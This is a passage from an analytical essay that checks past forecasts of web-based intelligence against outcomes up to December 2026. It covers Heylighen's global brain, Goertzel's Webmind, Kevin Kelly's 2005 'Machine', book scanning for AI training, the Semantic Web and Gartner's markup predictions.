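The third statement is that the global brain "avoids the bottleneck of knowledge acquisition" that had hampered AI, because it starts from what is already in documents and people's heads. This was partly right, since documents that people had written for one another did turn out to hold enough knowledge to get around the bottleneck. But they did so for AI, through language models trained on them, and Heylighen had contrasted his approach with AI, which he described as an attempt to build an independently intelligent system.

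The last statement, that "control will always remain in human hands", can only be proved false, because no date can confirm "always". Heylighen argued that something plus a brain will always be greater than the something alone, so evolution would keep the human brain as a component. But a person can slow a system down or overrule a correct answer, and then the combination does worse than the machine alone. He also expected dominant companies and governments to lose power over people who use the net, which is hard to reconcile with a few companies deciding what billions of people see first.

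### Goertzel's WorldWideBrain and Webmind

In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996, Goertzel drew a bolder forecast from the same analogy. He compared a web page that runs its own program to a neuron, or better, to a cluster of neurons, and a link to a synapse. He considered computing power the most serious problem in AI. No single computer could support human-level intelligence, but he believed all the computers on the web together already could.

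His own figures suggest otherwise. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion to 10 trillion neurons and that a typical workstation could simulate hundreds of simplified ones. Even the lower figure would require at least 100 million workstations, at a time when Heylighen and Bollen put the number of people on the web at "dozens of millions".

He also argued against building one large machine. If someone took three years to wire 100,000 chips together, and chip speeds doubled every 18 months, the finished machine would have only as much computing power as 25,000 new chips. The arithmetic is correct, but that is still a lot of computing power, and chips in one building can exchange data much faster than computers scattered across the internet. AI companies now train their models in buildings full of chips.

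Goertzel expected the web mind to arrive "certainly within a matter of years" and to mature into a largely autonomous system over "the next couple decades", or by about 2016. By then, he had been wrong about the outcome, the mechanism and the timing. He was still wrong about all three in December 2026 by his own definition, because he distinguished a web that thinks as a whole from intelligent agents that merely live on it, and today's AI agents are the second kind. His passing remark that a truly intelligent agent might live on the web in the long term, once single computers were powerful enough, was closer to what happened than his main forecast.

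Goertzel (2001) recounts in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that he and five co-founders raised enough seed money in early 1998 to run Webmind for a few months. They wanted to write a program that would read the internet, understand much of it and add new information, and so turn the net into a new form of intelligence. At one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. They tried to have the system learn language from patterns in texts, but this "didn't work very well", so they turned to rules written by linguists. By early 2001 they had more than 750,000 lines of code, but the engine was hundreds of times too slow to teach. An overseas investor pulled out after eight months of negotiations, another round of funding largely fell through, and the company closed on 2 April 2001.

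Webmind Inc. planned to complete the engine in mid-2002 and intended it to show "true human-level intelligence". The forecast was wrong about the timing. Whether the design could have worked can't be settled, because the money ran out before the staff could finish, but the evidence is against it. Goertzel thought the machine was three-quarters complete and blamed bad luck, weak marketing and poor preparation. But the engine's slowness was a technical failure, and it came before the bankruptcy. Some of the staff carried on unpaid, and ten years later Goertzel was still predicting human-level AI, by then on "a relatively modest-sized network of computers" with the internet as a background resource.

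Webmind's language work deserves a more generous judgment. Given their hardware, its engineers were probably right to give up on learning from text, which later succeeded with other methods and far more text and computing power.

### Where the analogy with the brain holds and where it fails

Web links resemble synapses in that both connect things, and a network can store knowledge in the pattern of its connections. Synapses also vary in strength, but an ordinary web link is either there or not, so Bollen and Heylighen had to create part of the resemblance themselves by adding link strengths in software.

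The premise that has held up best is that people's choices carry information about what belongs together. The noun networks showed this on a small scale, and recommendation services have shown it on a huge one. Kevin Kelly's "Machine" also depended on it. These choices can be biased, however, because people tend to click whatever is at the top of a list, which keeps it there. Bollen and Heylighen noticed this and found little distortion, but warned that two experiments were not an adequate sample.

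The analogy left out a training objective, a measure of answer quality that learning can improve. Bollen and Heylighen wrote that neural networks guide behaviour towards goals and correct their errors, and that the web did neither. Their rules fed people's behaviour back into the network, but a click strengthened a link even if the page behind it was useless. They suggested counting a click only if the reader stayed on the page for long enough or followed another link from it.

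In the noun networks, the instructions defined a good choice. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment* asks visitors to read all ten words, choose the most related one and avoid private associations, such as linking dogs to a father's red socks. People on the wider web have no such instructions and click for many reasons. Companies that wanted to learn from their behaviour had to decide what to reward. In 2012, for example, YouTube began favouring videos that people watched for longer. Language models have a clearer objective, which is to predict the next word.

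The analogy also gave website owners no reason to cooperate. Unlike brain cells, which belong to one body, websites compete for visitors. If three businesses owned the three pages in the earlier example, the shortcut from dogs to insurance would take visitors away from the vet, whose page made the connection. The insurer would gain from the shortcut, so it would have a reason to report visits that never happened, and the owner of the dog page couldn't easily check.

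Heylighen and Bollen argued that people would share knowledge because it loses no value when others have it too, but they added an exception in brackets: "unless this information controls access to a scarce resource!" That exception covers records of what people click on, which were the data their system needed most. The FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web says that attention will remain scarce however abundant information becomes, and whoever holds the click records is best placed to direct it.

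### The reply that a global brain already exists

Defenders can answer that these verdicts apply to one design, not to the broader idea. Heylighen defined the global brain as all people together with their computers and the links between them, a definition that includes company-run search engines and AI systems. In the 2011 interview he said that it already existed "to some degree" and that Wikipedia, recommendation systems and smartphones were advancing it. He claimed to have more or less forecast recommendation systems and smartphones in 1996. He also admitted that he had overlooked wikis and that the semantic reasoning he had expected had made little impact. His self-assessment was more candid than Kurzweil's.

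The definition is so broad that the claim could hardly turn out false. People and their communication networks have solved problems together for centuries, and the FAQ accepts that a slow global brain could exist without computers. The reply would be a forecast only if it specified something the whole can do that its parts cannot.

Heylighen considered measuring the global brain's intelligence "a hopeless quest". A hedgehog and a magpie can each solve problems that the other can't, so no single score ranks them. Goertzel mentioned a proposal by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter to take a weighted average of a system's performance over all possible problems. Heylighen objected that nobody can say objectively what all the possible problems are. This is a good objection to a universal score, but the global brain can be tested without one.

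A tester could choose 200 hard problems in advance and give them to individual experts, an AI system working alone, and a large open network of people using the same AI system. All three would have the same amount of time and the same access to the web. The claim would pass if the network solved a substantial number of problems that neither the experts nor the AI system alone could, and fail if it did no better than the AI system alone. New lists of similar difficulty each year would show whether the network was learning. The same results would test Heylighen's claim that a machine with a human brain added always beats the machine alone.

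## Forecasts that web users would teach a global machine

In his August 2005 essay for Wired, Kevin Kelly expected intelligence to emerge from the web by 2015. He thought people were already teaching the web whenever they used it, so it didn't need rules for changing the strength of links, like those Heylighen and Bollen had written.

He prepared more carefully than most forecasters. He spent weeks reading magazines from around 1995 to find out what people, including himself, had missed. Wired had expected something like television with 5,000 channels. Almost nobody had foreseen how much of the web ordinary users would make for one another.

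### Ten claims about 2015

Most of the essay's forecasts have a date, so each claim below gets one verdict for the end of 2015 and another for December 2026.

| Kelly's claim | 2015 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The web is the only operating system worth coding for | Miss | Miss |
| The network weeds out spam | Partial hit | Partial hit |
| The network stops viruses and attacks the moment they start | Miss | Miss |
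| The network as a whole never goes down | Hit | Hit |
| Billions of simple chips in products, sensors and cars are online | Hit | Hit |
| The machine takes over anything people do more than twice | Miss | Partial hit |
| The same question does not always get the same answer | Hit | Hit |
| People depend on the machine as their memory and do not feel themselves without it | Partial hit | Partial hit |
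| Everyone is a producer and no one is a consumer | Miss | Miss |
| Captions, links and clicks teach the machine | Partial hit | Partial hit |

The three hits deserve little credit, because simple baselines did equally well. Kelly pointed out that the network had already run for ten years without going down. In 2005, search results already changed whenever a company updated its index. The spread of connected chips was already a familiar forecast. Kelly told Newsweek in 1995 that the net would include "every traffic sensor in the world", according to Elon University's database. He also reported that two-thirds of the professionals in a 2004 survey accepted a forecast about networked devices in clothes, appliances and cars, and he called that forecast a safe bet.

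Chatbots fit Kelly's claim about changing answers better than search engines do, but for a different reason than he gave. He thought the machine's workings would become too complex to repeat. Chatbots' answers change because the software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random, and engineers can largely switch off this randomness.

Kelly was right that desktop operating systems would lose importance, but phone operating systems took much of their place. By 2015 Apple's and Google's app stores each offered more than a million apps. Much office software now runs in a browser, yet companies still write separate apps for the two phone systems.

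Kelly expected the network to have an "immune system" that would eliminate attacks at once and discourage people from trying again. This came about only in part, and companies' security staff had to build and run it. Google reported in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox, but in March of that year an attack on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, went on for days.

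The claim about routine was far too early. AI agents now do many repetitive office tasks for people who use them, but "anything we do more than twice" also includes physical chores such as washing dishes. The claim about memory was partly right, since phones had taken over remembering telephone numbers, directions and appointments by 2015. Whether many people without a phone felt "as if they'd had a lobotomy" is hard to judge because there is no obvious threshold for that feeling.

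Kelly's largest error was to overestimate how much people would produce. He noted that Americans had published 175,000 books in a year, and predicted that in the near future everyone alive would, on average, write a book, a song and a computer program. At 175,000 books a year, Americans would publish about 12 million in 70 years, or one for every 24 people, so output would have to rise 24-fold to meet his forecast. By 2015, self-publishing had raised it only several-fold. Consumers did not disappear either. In 2015, Netflix alone accounted for more than a third of North American download traffic at peak hours.

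Writing a book has since become very cheap. Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a lawsuit by publishers and the novelist Scott Turow against Google, alleges that Google's Gemini can produce a 100-page murder mystery in 20 minutes for 39 cents. A few people with such software could raise the average to one book per person, but everyone else would still be a consumer. Kelly had noticed that forecasters in 1995 underestimated how much users would contribute, but he overestimated it for 2015.

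### The forecast in the newspaper headline

In November 2005 the Sydney Morning Herald printed a shortened version of the essay, Kelly's *Unto us the Machine is born* (2005). It ran under a much bolder forecast that by 2015 a "globe-spanning artificial consciousness" would have killed the internet as we know it.

Kelly wrote that the network would have "enough complexity to begin to learn" and would become an extension of people's minds. He expected it to keep running throughout the decade, and his text does not use the word "consciousness". A scorer who relied on the headline, which makes a claim the text does not, would record one large miss and overlook the mixed results in the table.

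The editing also changed the text in small ways that could alter a verdict on Kelly's forecast. He had written that links between captions and pictures form a neural net that "can learn", but the newspaper printed "learns". It also printed that the public had once "just about only uploaded", when Kelly's point was that the industry had expected people only to download.

The headline had some basis in Kelly's own writing. He wrote that the web had produced "a new mind for an old species", and his 1994 book *Out of Control* had gone further. In the passage in Elon University's database, he predicts machines that "become alive, smart, and evolve", along with a global mind whose thoughts people would be unaware of, because the parts of a mind cannot understand the whole. That last claim cannot be tested, because people who cannot notice the global mind's thoughts have no way to find out that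 it doesn't exist.

### Pages as neurons and links as synapses

Kelly supported his forecast by comparing the web with the brain. He wrote that each had "hundreds of billions" of pages or neurons, and that the dozens of links on each page added up to a trillion links. The brain had about 100 times as many synapses, he wrote, but the web was doubling in size every few years, unlike the brain.

His figures are inconsistent. He put the web at more than 600 billion pages, which at 24 links each would have about 14 trillion links, but he gave a total of only a trillion. He probably included pages that websites generate on request in the 600 billion, but counted only links between static pages in the trillion. At 24 links each, a trillion links would need only about 42 billion static pages. His figure for the number of neurons in the brain was also too high, since later counts put it at about 86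 billion.

Even if the count had been right, matching the brain's number of synapses would have been a poor reason to expect the web to think. By that count, the web needed to grow a hundredfold to match them, which is between six and seven doublings. At one doubling every three years, it would have caught up around 2025.

The number of connections in a network is a poor measure of its intelligence. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had the same 60 million weights before training as afterwards, because training changed only their values. The web of 2005 had many thousands of times as many links but couldn't identify what was in a picture. Neuron counts are similarly misleading, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

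A link also does much less than a synapse. A synapse passes on signals whenever its neuron fires, but a link does nothing until somebody clicks on it, and the page it leads to does not combine what arrives from different links. Size matters when a network is being trained, and larger language models have generally done better than smaller ones, but Kelly had no training procedure that could use the web's size.

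Kelly also cited Ray Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed for intelligence, which he thought the web had already passed. He wrote that some AI researchers had therefore "switched their bets" to the net, and named Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Hillis, he said, now believed that the first real AI would emerge in the global network rather than in a stand-alone supercomputer such as the one IBM had proposed for simulating a brain. If Kelly reported this view correctly, the forecast was wrong as of December 2026. Companies train their AI systems on purpose-built machines in data centres, although much of the training data comes from the web.

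### How captions and links did teach machines

The claim about teaching is the most valuable in the essay, because part of it was right and far from obvious. Kelly asked who would write the software for his machine and answered that everyone would, by tagging photographs and by clicking on whatever they thought was important. The claim looks different once its parts are separated:

| Part | Claim | 2015 | December 2026 |
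|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | A machine that can name images and answer questions | Partial hit | Hit |
| Mechanism | The web itself learns as people caption, link and click | Miss | Miss |
| Timing | Learning is under way by 2015 | Partial hit | Partial hit |
| Labour | Ordinary users do the teaching, unpaid | Partial hit | Partial hit |

Flickr, the photo-sharing site Kelly had in mind, supplied many of the ImageNet photographs, though the organisers paid workers to label them and did not rely on users' tags. In November 2015, just within his deadline, researchers at Facebook described image networks that they had trained on 100 million Flickr photographs, using the words in the captions as labels, which is very close to what he had described. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures and accompanying texts from the internet.

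CLIP's training also shows that Kelly left out the role of engineers. People supplied the captions, but engineers decided what would count as a correct answer and how CLIP's two networks would change after a wrong one. For example, the software might be given photographs of a dog, a bridge and a cake, with their three captions. One network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each caption. The software measures how similar the lists are for all nine possible pairs of photograph and caption, then adjusts the networks' weights so that the three correct pairs become more similar and the six wrong ones less so. It repeats this with enormous numbers of pairs.

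Engineers also decided which web text language models would learn from. According to the lawsuit by Hachette Book Group and others, Google trained LaMDA, a 2021 language model, on 2.97 billion documents, about 371 million of which came from a collection named C4. Google made C4 by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to remove menus, error messages, duplicate text, offensive language, source code and any line containing "terms of use".

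Links mattered less than Kelly expected. He thought that cross-references between Wikipedia articles were "how neural nets answer questions", but language models learn mainly from the words, and developers commonly strip out the links when they prepare web text. Links did help developers choose text. For GPT-2, a model from 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. In this case, users did unknowingly teach a machine what they thought was important.

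Kelly was therefore right about where the teaching signal would come from, but wrong to expect the network itself to be the learner. He wrote that the brain has "no department full of programming cells" and that its cells program themselves by being used. AI companies, however, have engineers who collect the data, design the neural networks and run the training, and a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people are using it. Companies may train a later version on users' conversations, which gives some support to his remark that "our questions program the Machine", but engineers select and prepare those conversations first.

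Kelly's machine included billions of human minds, so one could defend his forecast by counting the engineers as part of the machine. But that would make the forecast as hard to prove wrong as Heylighen's broad definition of the global brain. It would also make Kelly's comparison with brain cells pointless, since he used it to explain why nobody would have to do the programming.

The idea that web users could teach machines predated Kelly's 2005 forecast. In the ESP Game, which was online by 2003, pairs of strangers labelled pictures for computers by trying to type the same word. But Kelly deserves credit for seeing that people would produce such data through ordinary use of the web, and on a vastly larger scale. He expected them to do so as part of a "gift economy", and did not foresee how many of them would object when companies trained commercial products on their work.

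He later changed his mind about the mechanism. Kelly (2010), in *A New Kind of Mind*, still imagined an AI that "learns and improves itself". In an October 2014 article for Wired, summarised in History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World*, he credited the progress of AI to cheap parallel computing, large amounts of data and better algorithms. That was a good explanation, but it came two years after the ImageNet result. Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, published in his original target year, expected people to build many different kinds of mind and did not mention a single global machine.

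### Google's plan to build an AI

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, imagined a similar machine but expected a company to build it. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," he said in an interview that Fortune (2025) dates to October 2000. In the full text, included in the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, he said the ultimate search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted. It could answer any question, "because almost everything is on the Web, right?" He added that Google was "nowhere near doing that now" but could get closer step by step.

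This is closer to a goal than a forecast, and it has no date. As of December 2026, the goal has been partly met. AI systems answer a huge range of questions in ordinary language, often with the help of a web search, but they sometimes misunderstand the question or give a wrong answer. It was right about who would do the work, since paid engineers did it, many of them at Google. Steady improvement of a search engine contributed, but the progress also required the transformer, which OpenAI turned into a popular chatbot before Google did.

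A better-known version of Page's view is weaker evidence because Kelly published it some twelve years after the conversation, when AI was in the news again. In the 2014 Wired article, Kelly recalled asking Page around 2002 why Google was giving away web search. Page replied, "Oh, we're really making an AI", and Afflictor's blog post *Oh, We're Really Making An AI* took its title from that reply. The interview from 2000 recorded Page's view at the time.

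George Dyson, a historian of technology, heard a more specific version when he visited Google in October 2005. *Turing's Cathedral* (Dyson, 2005) reports that one of his hosts told him after a talk that Google was not scanning all those books for people to read. "We are scanning them to be read by an AI," the host said. Dyson published the remark within days, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. But he did not name the host, and one employee's comment does not establish what the company intended.

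Dyson's own forecast resembled Kelly's. He thought that once people's searches had mapped the digital world, pieces of code would "inevitably" move in and start interacting with one another, without programmers specifying where or when. He admitted that his idea of how a true AI would show itself was "a non-testable hypothesis, for now". In the same essay, he made a testable forecast that the internet would run out of 32-bit addresses within ten years. The central pool of addresses was empty by February 2011.

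### Who scanned books for an AI to read

Court records confirm that at least one company did what Dyson's host described, though it was not Google. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project in February 2024 and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". The company bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. According to Hershberger's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (2026), the company called this Project Panama and did not want people to know about it.

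Anthropic had earlier downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections. The judge ruled that training language models on the authors' books was fair use, meaning that copyright law allowed it without permission. The judge also ruled that scanning the printed books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

The order also describes a process that bore little resemblance to a network teaching itself. Engineers picked the books they thought best for training and compared the results of using more, fewer and different books. They removed page numbers and repeated headers, and converted the text into numbered fragments before training. The company particularly valued writing that "an editor would approve of", unlike the "messy participation" that Kelly celebrated. The court found that the company could have managed without books, but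 at greater cost.

Page's remark that almost everything was on the web also needs qualifying, since companies spent considerable sums to obtain books from elsewhere. But books only supplemented web text. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) write in *Institutional Books 1.0* that the vast majority of language models' training data comes from the English-speaking web.

In 2025 Cargnelutti and colleagues released the text of 983,004 volumes that Google had scanned from Harvard's library, which joined the scanning programme in 2006. All the volumes are believed to be out of copyright, and most of those they could date were published between 1820 and 1920. They released the text for uses that include training AI, whether or not Google scanned the books for that purpose.

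How Google used its own scans is disputed. The Hachette Book Group lawsuit alleges that the company trained early versions of Gemini on books it had obtained for Google Books and other services. The internal warnings quoted as evidence mostly concern Google Play Books, an online shop that publishers supply with digital copies, so they don't show that Google used the library scans Dyson's host was talking about. PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026) reports that on 8 October the judge was still considering whether to send the case to California.

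The host's remark, read as a general forecast that people would scan books for an AI to read, had come true by December 2026. It remains unclear whether the remark correctly explained why Google was scanning them in 2005. Planning documents from that year could settle the matter, but the complaint's evidence about Google's motives concerns the later development of its language models.

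## Forecasts of a Semantic Web read by software agents

The Semantic Web was a plan for people to describe their data for software deliberately, whereas web users had taught machines as a by-product of captioning photographs and posting links. Berners-Lee and colleagues explained how the plan would work in a 2001 article. It includes a story in which Lucy's agent arranges her mother's physical therapy, so the agents they imagined can be compared step by step with those of December 2026. They gave no date beyond "in the near future", but in 2007 the research firm Gartner forecast how many websites would take part and by when.

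### How software would draw conclusions from web pages

The basic unit of Semantic Web data is a triple, a statement with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Dr Hartman) (works at) (the clinic). The standard for writing triples, the Resource Description Framework (RDF), identifies things and relations by web-style addresses so that software can tell whether two sites mean the same thing. Berners-Lee and colleagues imagine a firm that hires clowns to take balloons to its customers. Many of the clowns end up entertaining postal workers, because "address" in the firm's database means the billing address, which is often a post office box. Separate identifiers for billing and street addresses would prevent this.

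Sites may also use different terms for the same thing. An ontology can state that "zip code" in one database means the same as "postal code" in another. It can also contain rules of inference, such as the one used to place a Cornell address in New York State.

Suppose Lucy's agent is looking for physical therapy that her mother's insurance covers, and it finds one fact on each of three sites:

| Site | Subject | Predicate | Object |
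|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Dr Hartman | works at | Hartman and Strauss |
| Professional register | Dr Hartman | is a | physiotherapist |
| Insurer | Hartman and Strauss | accepts | the mother's plan |

No site states that the plan covers physical therapy at this clinic. An ontology could supply what is missing:

1. "Physiotherapist" is equivalent to "physical therapist".
2. If a physical therapist works at a clinic, the clinic offers physical therapy.
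3. If a clinic offers a treatment and accepts a plan, the plan covers that treatment there.

The agent applies these in order and concludes that the mother is covered. The story needs some reasoning of this kind because the insurer's list of physical therapists omits the clinic the agent picks. The agent reports that it verified the clinic's status "by other means".

Other software can check such a chain of reasoning, and the article predicted that agents would exchange "proofs" so that users could question surprising answers. But a valid proof guarantees a true answer only if its facts and rules are true. The third rule is doubtful, since an insurer might cover a clinic's X-rays but not its physical therapy. Somebody would have to add every such exception to the rules and keep the rules up to date.

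### Lucy's errand in December 2026

Lucy's brother Pete rejects the agent's first plan because the hospital is across town and he would have to drive back in rush hour. His own agent searches again with stricter preferences, using data that Lucy's agent has already sorted. It finds a closer clinic with earlier times, but Pete has to move a couple of less important appointments.

A step in the table below is a hit if an American adult can use a widely available AI agent to do it for most clinics. It is a partial hit if this works only for some clinics or some patients. The story has no date, so the verdicts apply only to December 2026.

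| Step in the story | What does it now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy tells her agent what she wants | A language model interprets ordinary speech or text | Hit |
| The agent gets the prescription from the doctor's computer | A connection to the patient's electronic record | Partial hit |
| It finds well-rated clinics nearby that the insurance covers | Web search, and tool connections to booking services | Partial hit |
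| It matches free appointments with two people's diaries | Tool connections to calendars and booking services | Partial hit |
| It negotiates a payment to the service that finds clinics | Contracts between companies | Miss |
| Pete's agent takes over the search from Lucy's | Usually Pete and Lucy themselves | Miss |
| It reserves a time and asks both of them to approve | A tool connection to the clinic's calendar | Partial hit |
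| It explains how it found the clinic | A language model writes an explanation | Partial hit |

Booking has advanced furthest. Zocdoc, an American company that has connected patients with doctors' schedules for nearly twenty years, opened its service to AI agents in 2026. Adults in the United States have been able to book through Google's Gemini since August, as Pennic (2026) reports in *Zocdoc and Google Partner to Enable Agentic Booking Inside Gemini*. In *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse*, Pennic (2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, can compare available appointments with more than 200,000 providers and put a confirmed booking on the provider's calendar. For some insurers, Muse can also check the patient's coverage and remaining deductible.

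Muse reaches Zocdoc through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. A service that uses MCP gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it requires. The model might fill in "physical therapy", an insurance plan and a postcode, and get back a list of available appointment times as structured data. The 2001 article similarly described services advertising what they did in directories like the Yellow Pages. Its agents would have needed an ontology to work out what an advertisement meant, but a language model can read the description.

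Where no such connection exists, an agent can read ordinary web pages and fill in forms. *HLTH26* (Pennic, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched "computer-use" agents for healthcare in November, which operate software through its screens as a person would. But the open web often lacks the facts an agent needs. Kharraz (2026) argues in *will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* that an agent relying on scraped pages cannot verify that a dermatologist is in the patient's insurance network and free on Thursday at 10:15. Kharraz runs Zocdoc, so he has an interest in making this argument, but he is right that an outdated page can mislead even a very capable model.

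The prescription step is a partial hit. Since the end of 2022, US rules have required developers of certified record systems to offer a standard connection for patients' apps, and some AI assistants can use it. But access still depends on the record system, and Lucy would need her mother's authorisation.

Clinics may not want to deal with agents at all, though the 2001 story assumes that every clinic will cooperate. Hughes (2026), in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, reports that agents must register with Zocdoc and get the patient's consent before they book or cancel, and that Kharraz called opening Zocdoc to agents a "contrarian move" in a wary industry. Bruce (2026), in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, reports that the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, says health systems must choose between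 blocking patients' agents and building their own.

The number of people who use these services is also unclear. Kharraz writes that agent traffic on Zocdoc doubled about every 10 days from early September, and Hughes puts the growth since July at nearly 30-fold. Neither gives a starting figure, so agents could still account for a small share of all bookings.

Payment also works differently from the 2001 article, where a diagram shows Lucy's agent agreeing on a payment to the service that finds clinics. In 2026 healthcare providers pay Zocdoc for bringing them new patients, and Kharraz writes that Zocdoc can also generate revenue for the companies behind some agents. Such a company has a reason to steer Lucy towards clinics that pay, even if a better one is nearby. The story does not include this conflict of interest.

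### Whether the agents needed HAL

Berners-Lee and colleagues wrote that a software agent could find Dr Hartman's working days because the clinic's office manager, who had never taken a computer science course, had added the data with off-the-shelf software. The agent would not need "artificial intelligence on the scale of 2001's Hal or Star Wars's C-3PO".

The claim that software agents would not need advanced artificial intelligence is correct for reading a single page. A short program can read opening hours that are properly labeled, and search engines do so routinely. Booking doesn't need advanced AI either. Zocdoc was matching patients with appointments by insurer and availability long before language models could help.

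Agents that could take a request in ordinary words and carry it out on sites not prepared for them arrived only with language models. The article had pointed out that a program looking for James Hendler's doctorate on his ordinary home page would have to guess that a biography might mention it and then understand the English, so it "would have to be very complex". That was right, and the three authors took it as a reason to add markup. AI companies instead built programs complex enough to read ordinary pages, so site owners did not have to add any.

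It is impossible to know whether simple agents would have been enough if everyone had marked up their pages, because publishers never did the work. The article also predicted that some agents would go further and use AI for complicated chains of tasks.

A research team could test the premise now by choosing 200 errands like Lucy's, converting the web pages and records they require into RDF with suitable ontologies, and writing agents without language models. If these agents completed most of the errands, the premise would be technically sound. The amount of work the conversion took would show whether the approach had ever been practical.

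The forecast as a whole gets mixed verdicts:

| Part | Claim | "Near future" | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Agents carry out tasks of several steps across the web for ordinary people | Undecidable | Partial hit |
| Mechanism | Websites supply data that software can process | Undecidable | Partial hit |
| Mechanism | Ontologies and rules let agents make sense of that data | Undecidable | Miss |
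| Timing | Significant new abilities come soon | Undecidable | Miss |
| Labour | Ordinary users mark up pages and add definitions and rules | Undecidable | Partial hit |

The claim about labour is partly right because millions of site owners publish markup with off-the-shelf software. Few of them write definitions or rules, and many probably don't know the markup exists. Bizer, Eckert and colleagues note in *Deployment of RDFa, Microdata, and Microformats on the Web* that Drupal 7, a popular program for running websites, labelled every page by default. Doctors on Zocdoc became available to Gemini and Muse without doing anything. In both cases a software company did the work that the office manager does in the article.

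### Gartner's forecasts and the counts

Herman (2007), in *Semantic Web Adoption*, a set of slides from the World Wide Web Consortium, quotes Gartner's forecasts of that year for "semantic hypertext". Herman explains the term as formats such as RDFa and microformats, which add labels to an ordinary web page so that software can identify, for example, a certain number as a price.

| Gartner's forecast | Count nearest the date | Verdict for the date | December 2026 |
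|---|---|---|---|
| By 2012, 80% of public websites use some semantic markup | 5.6% | Miss | Partial hit |
| By 2012, 15% of public websites use more extensive ontologies | Below 5.6% | Miss | Undecidable |
| By 2017, most web pages have some semantic markup | 38.9% | Miss | Hit |

The counts come from Web Data Commons, a research project that looks for markup in the Common Crawl archive. For the early 2012 counts, Bizer and colleagues searched 3 billion pages from 40.6 million websites. The later figures are from Web Data Commons' *RDFa, Microdata, and Microformat October 2016 Data Set* and from announcements by Primpeli (2018), Brinkmann (2024) and Brinkmann (2025).

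| Crawl | Pages with markup | Websites with markup |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2012 | 12.3% | 5.6% |
| October 2016 | 38% | 16.5% |
| November 2017 | 38.9% | 28.4% |
| Autumn 2023 | 50.6% | 42.9% |
| October 2024 | 51.3% | 44.1% |

Gartner's forecast for 2012 was too high by 74 percentage points. Fewer than 6% of websites used markup, so a forecast of zero would have been more accurate. Even among the 100 most visited websites, Bizer and colleagues found markup on only about 75%.

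The forecast about pages did better. Web Data Commons' *WebDataCommons releases 86.4 billion quads Microdata, Embedded JSON-LD, RDFa, and Microformat data* reports that the share was 46.9% in autumn 2022. The share therefore passed half within the following year, about six years late.

Counting pages gives a different result from counting websites because a few websites are enormous. YouTube alone had 93.1 million pages in the 2012 crawl, while 37.5 million websites had fewer than 100 each. A decision at YouTube could therefore move the share of pages by 3 points but would hardly affect the share of websites.

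Changes in the crawl also affect the measured share of websites with markup. Between October 2016 and November 2017, that share rose from 16.5% to 28.4%, partly because the crawl shrank from 34 million websites to 26 million. The number of websites with markup rose from 5.6 million to 7.4 million. Primpeli warned that the two crawls were hard to compare, because the second went much deeper into some sites and less deep into others.

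Another survey, W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of structured data formats* (2026), shows much higher adoption. The share of websites with some structured data rose from 44.9% in January 2018 to 78.7% in April 2026, just short of Gartner's 80%. The most common format, on 70.6% of websites, was Open Graph, which Facebook developed so that shared links would appear with a title and a picture. Brinkmann's count for 2024 must leave out most Open Graph labels, since they are a kind of RDFa and he found RDFa on only about 1% of websites. Whether Gartner's 80% has been nearly reached or barely half reached depends mostly on whether link previews count as semantic markup. It seems fair to call the forecast partly right as of 2026, 14 years after its target date.

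Practitioners were more cautious than Gartner. Cardoso (2007), in *The Semantic Web Vision*, thought mainstream adoption was "still five to ten years away", or between 2012 and 2017. He never defined "mainstream", so the forecast can't be judged, though if it means half of all websites, he was also wrong. He had surveyed 627 people, two-thirds of them academics. InformationWeek's *Semantic Web Visions* reports his conclusion that 70% of people working on the Semantic Web were committed to putting real systems into use within two years. It also reports that the publisher of a forthcoming 350-page industry study of the "semantic wave" had no plans to add machine-readable markup to the study.

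### Simple markup and ontologies

Lucy's agent needed far more than a label specifying which picture Facebook should show. Simple markup names a thing and a few of its properties. An ontology, as in the article's example of computer science departments, also includes the facts that professors work at universities and generally have doctorates, so software can draw conclusions about a professor it hasn't encountered before.

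Gartner's forecast of 15% for "more extensive" ontologies was almost certainly too high for 2012, when fewer than 6% of websites had any markup. The use of GoodRelations, an expressive vocabulary for online shops, better indicates how common extensive ontologies were. Bizer and colleagues found its class for offers on fewer than 1,600 of 40.6 million websites. Some organisations published databases separately from their web pages, but a well-known catalogue of these databases listed only about 300 in 2011.

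Much of the later growth was also shallow. JSON-LD, a format that keeps the data in a separate block on the page, is now the most common format in Web Data Commons' counts. In 2017, 80% of the websites that used it described their search function with it, and only 0.1% described offers for sale, according to Primpeli.

The markup has since become more useful. Brinkmann found that the average page with JSON-LD had 57 triples in 2024, up from 10 in 2015. The number of websites that described products grew from 581,000 in 2017 to 3.3 million, partly because the crawl was larger. Their share of all websites rose from about 2% to about 9%. Descriptions of local businesses, the kind a clinic might publish, appeared on 4% of websites.

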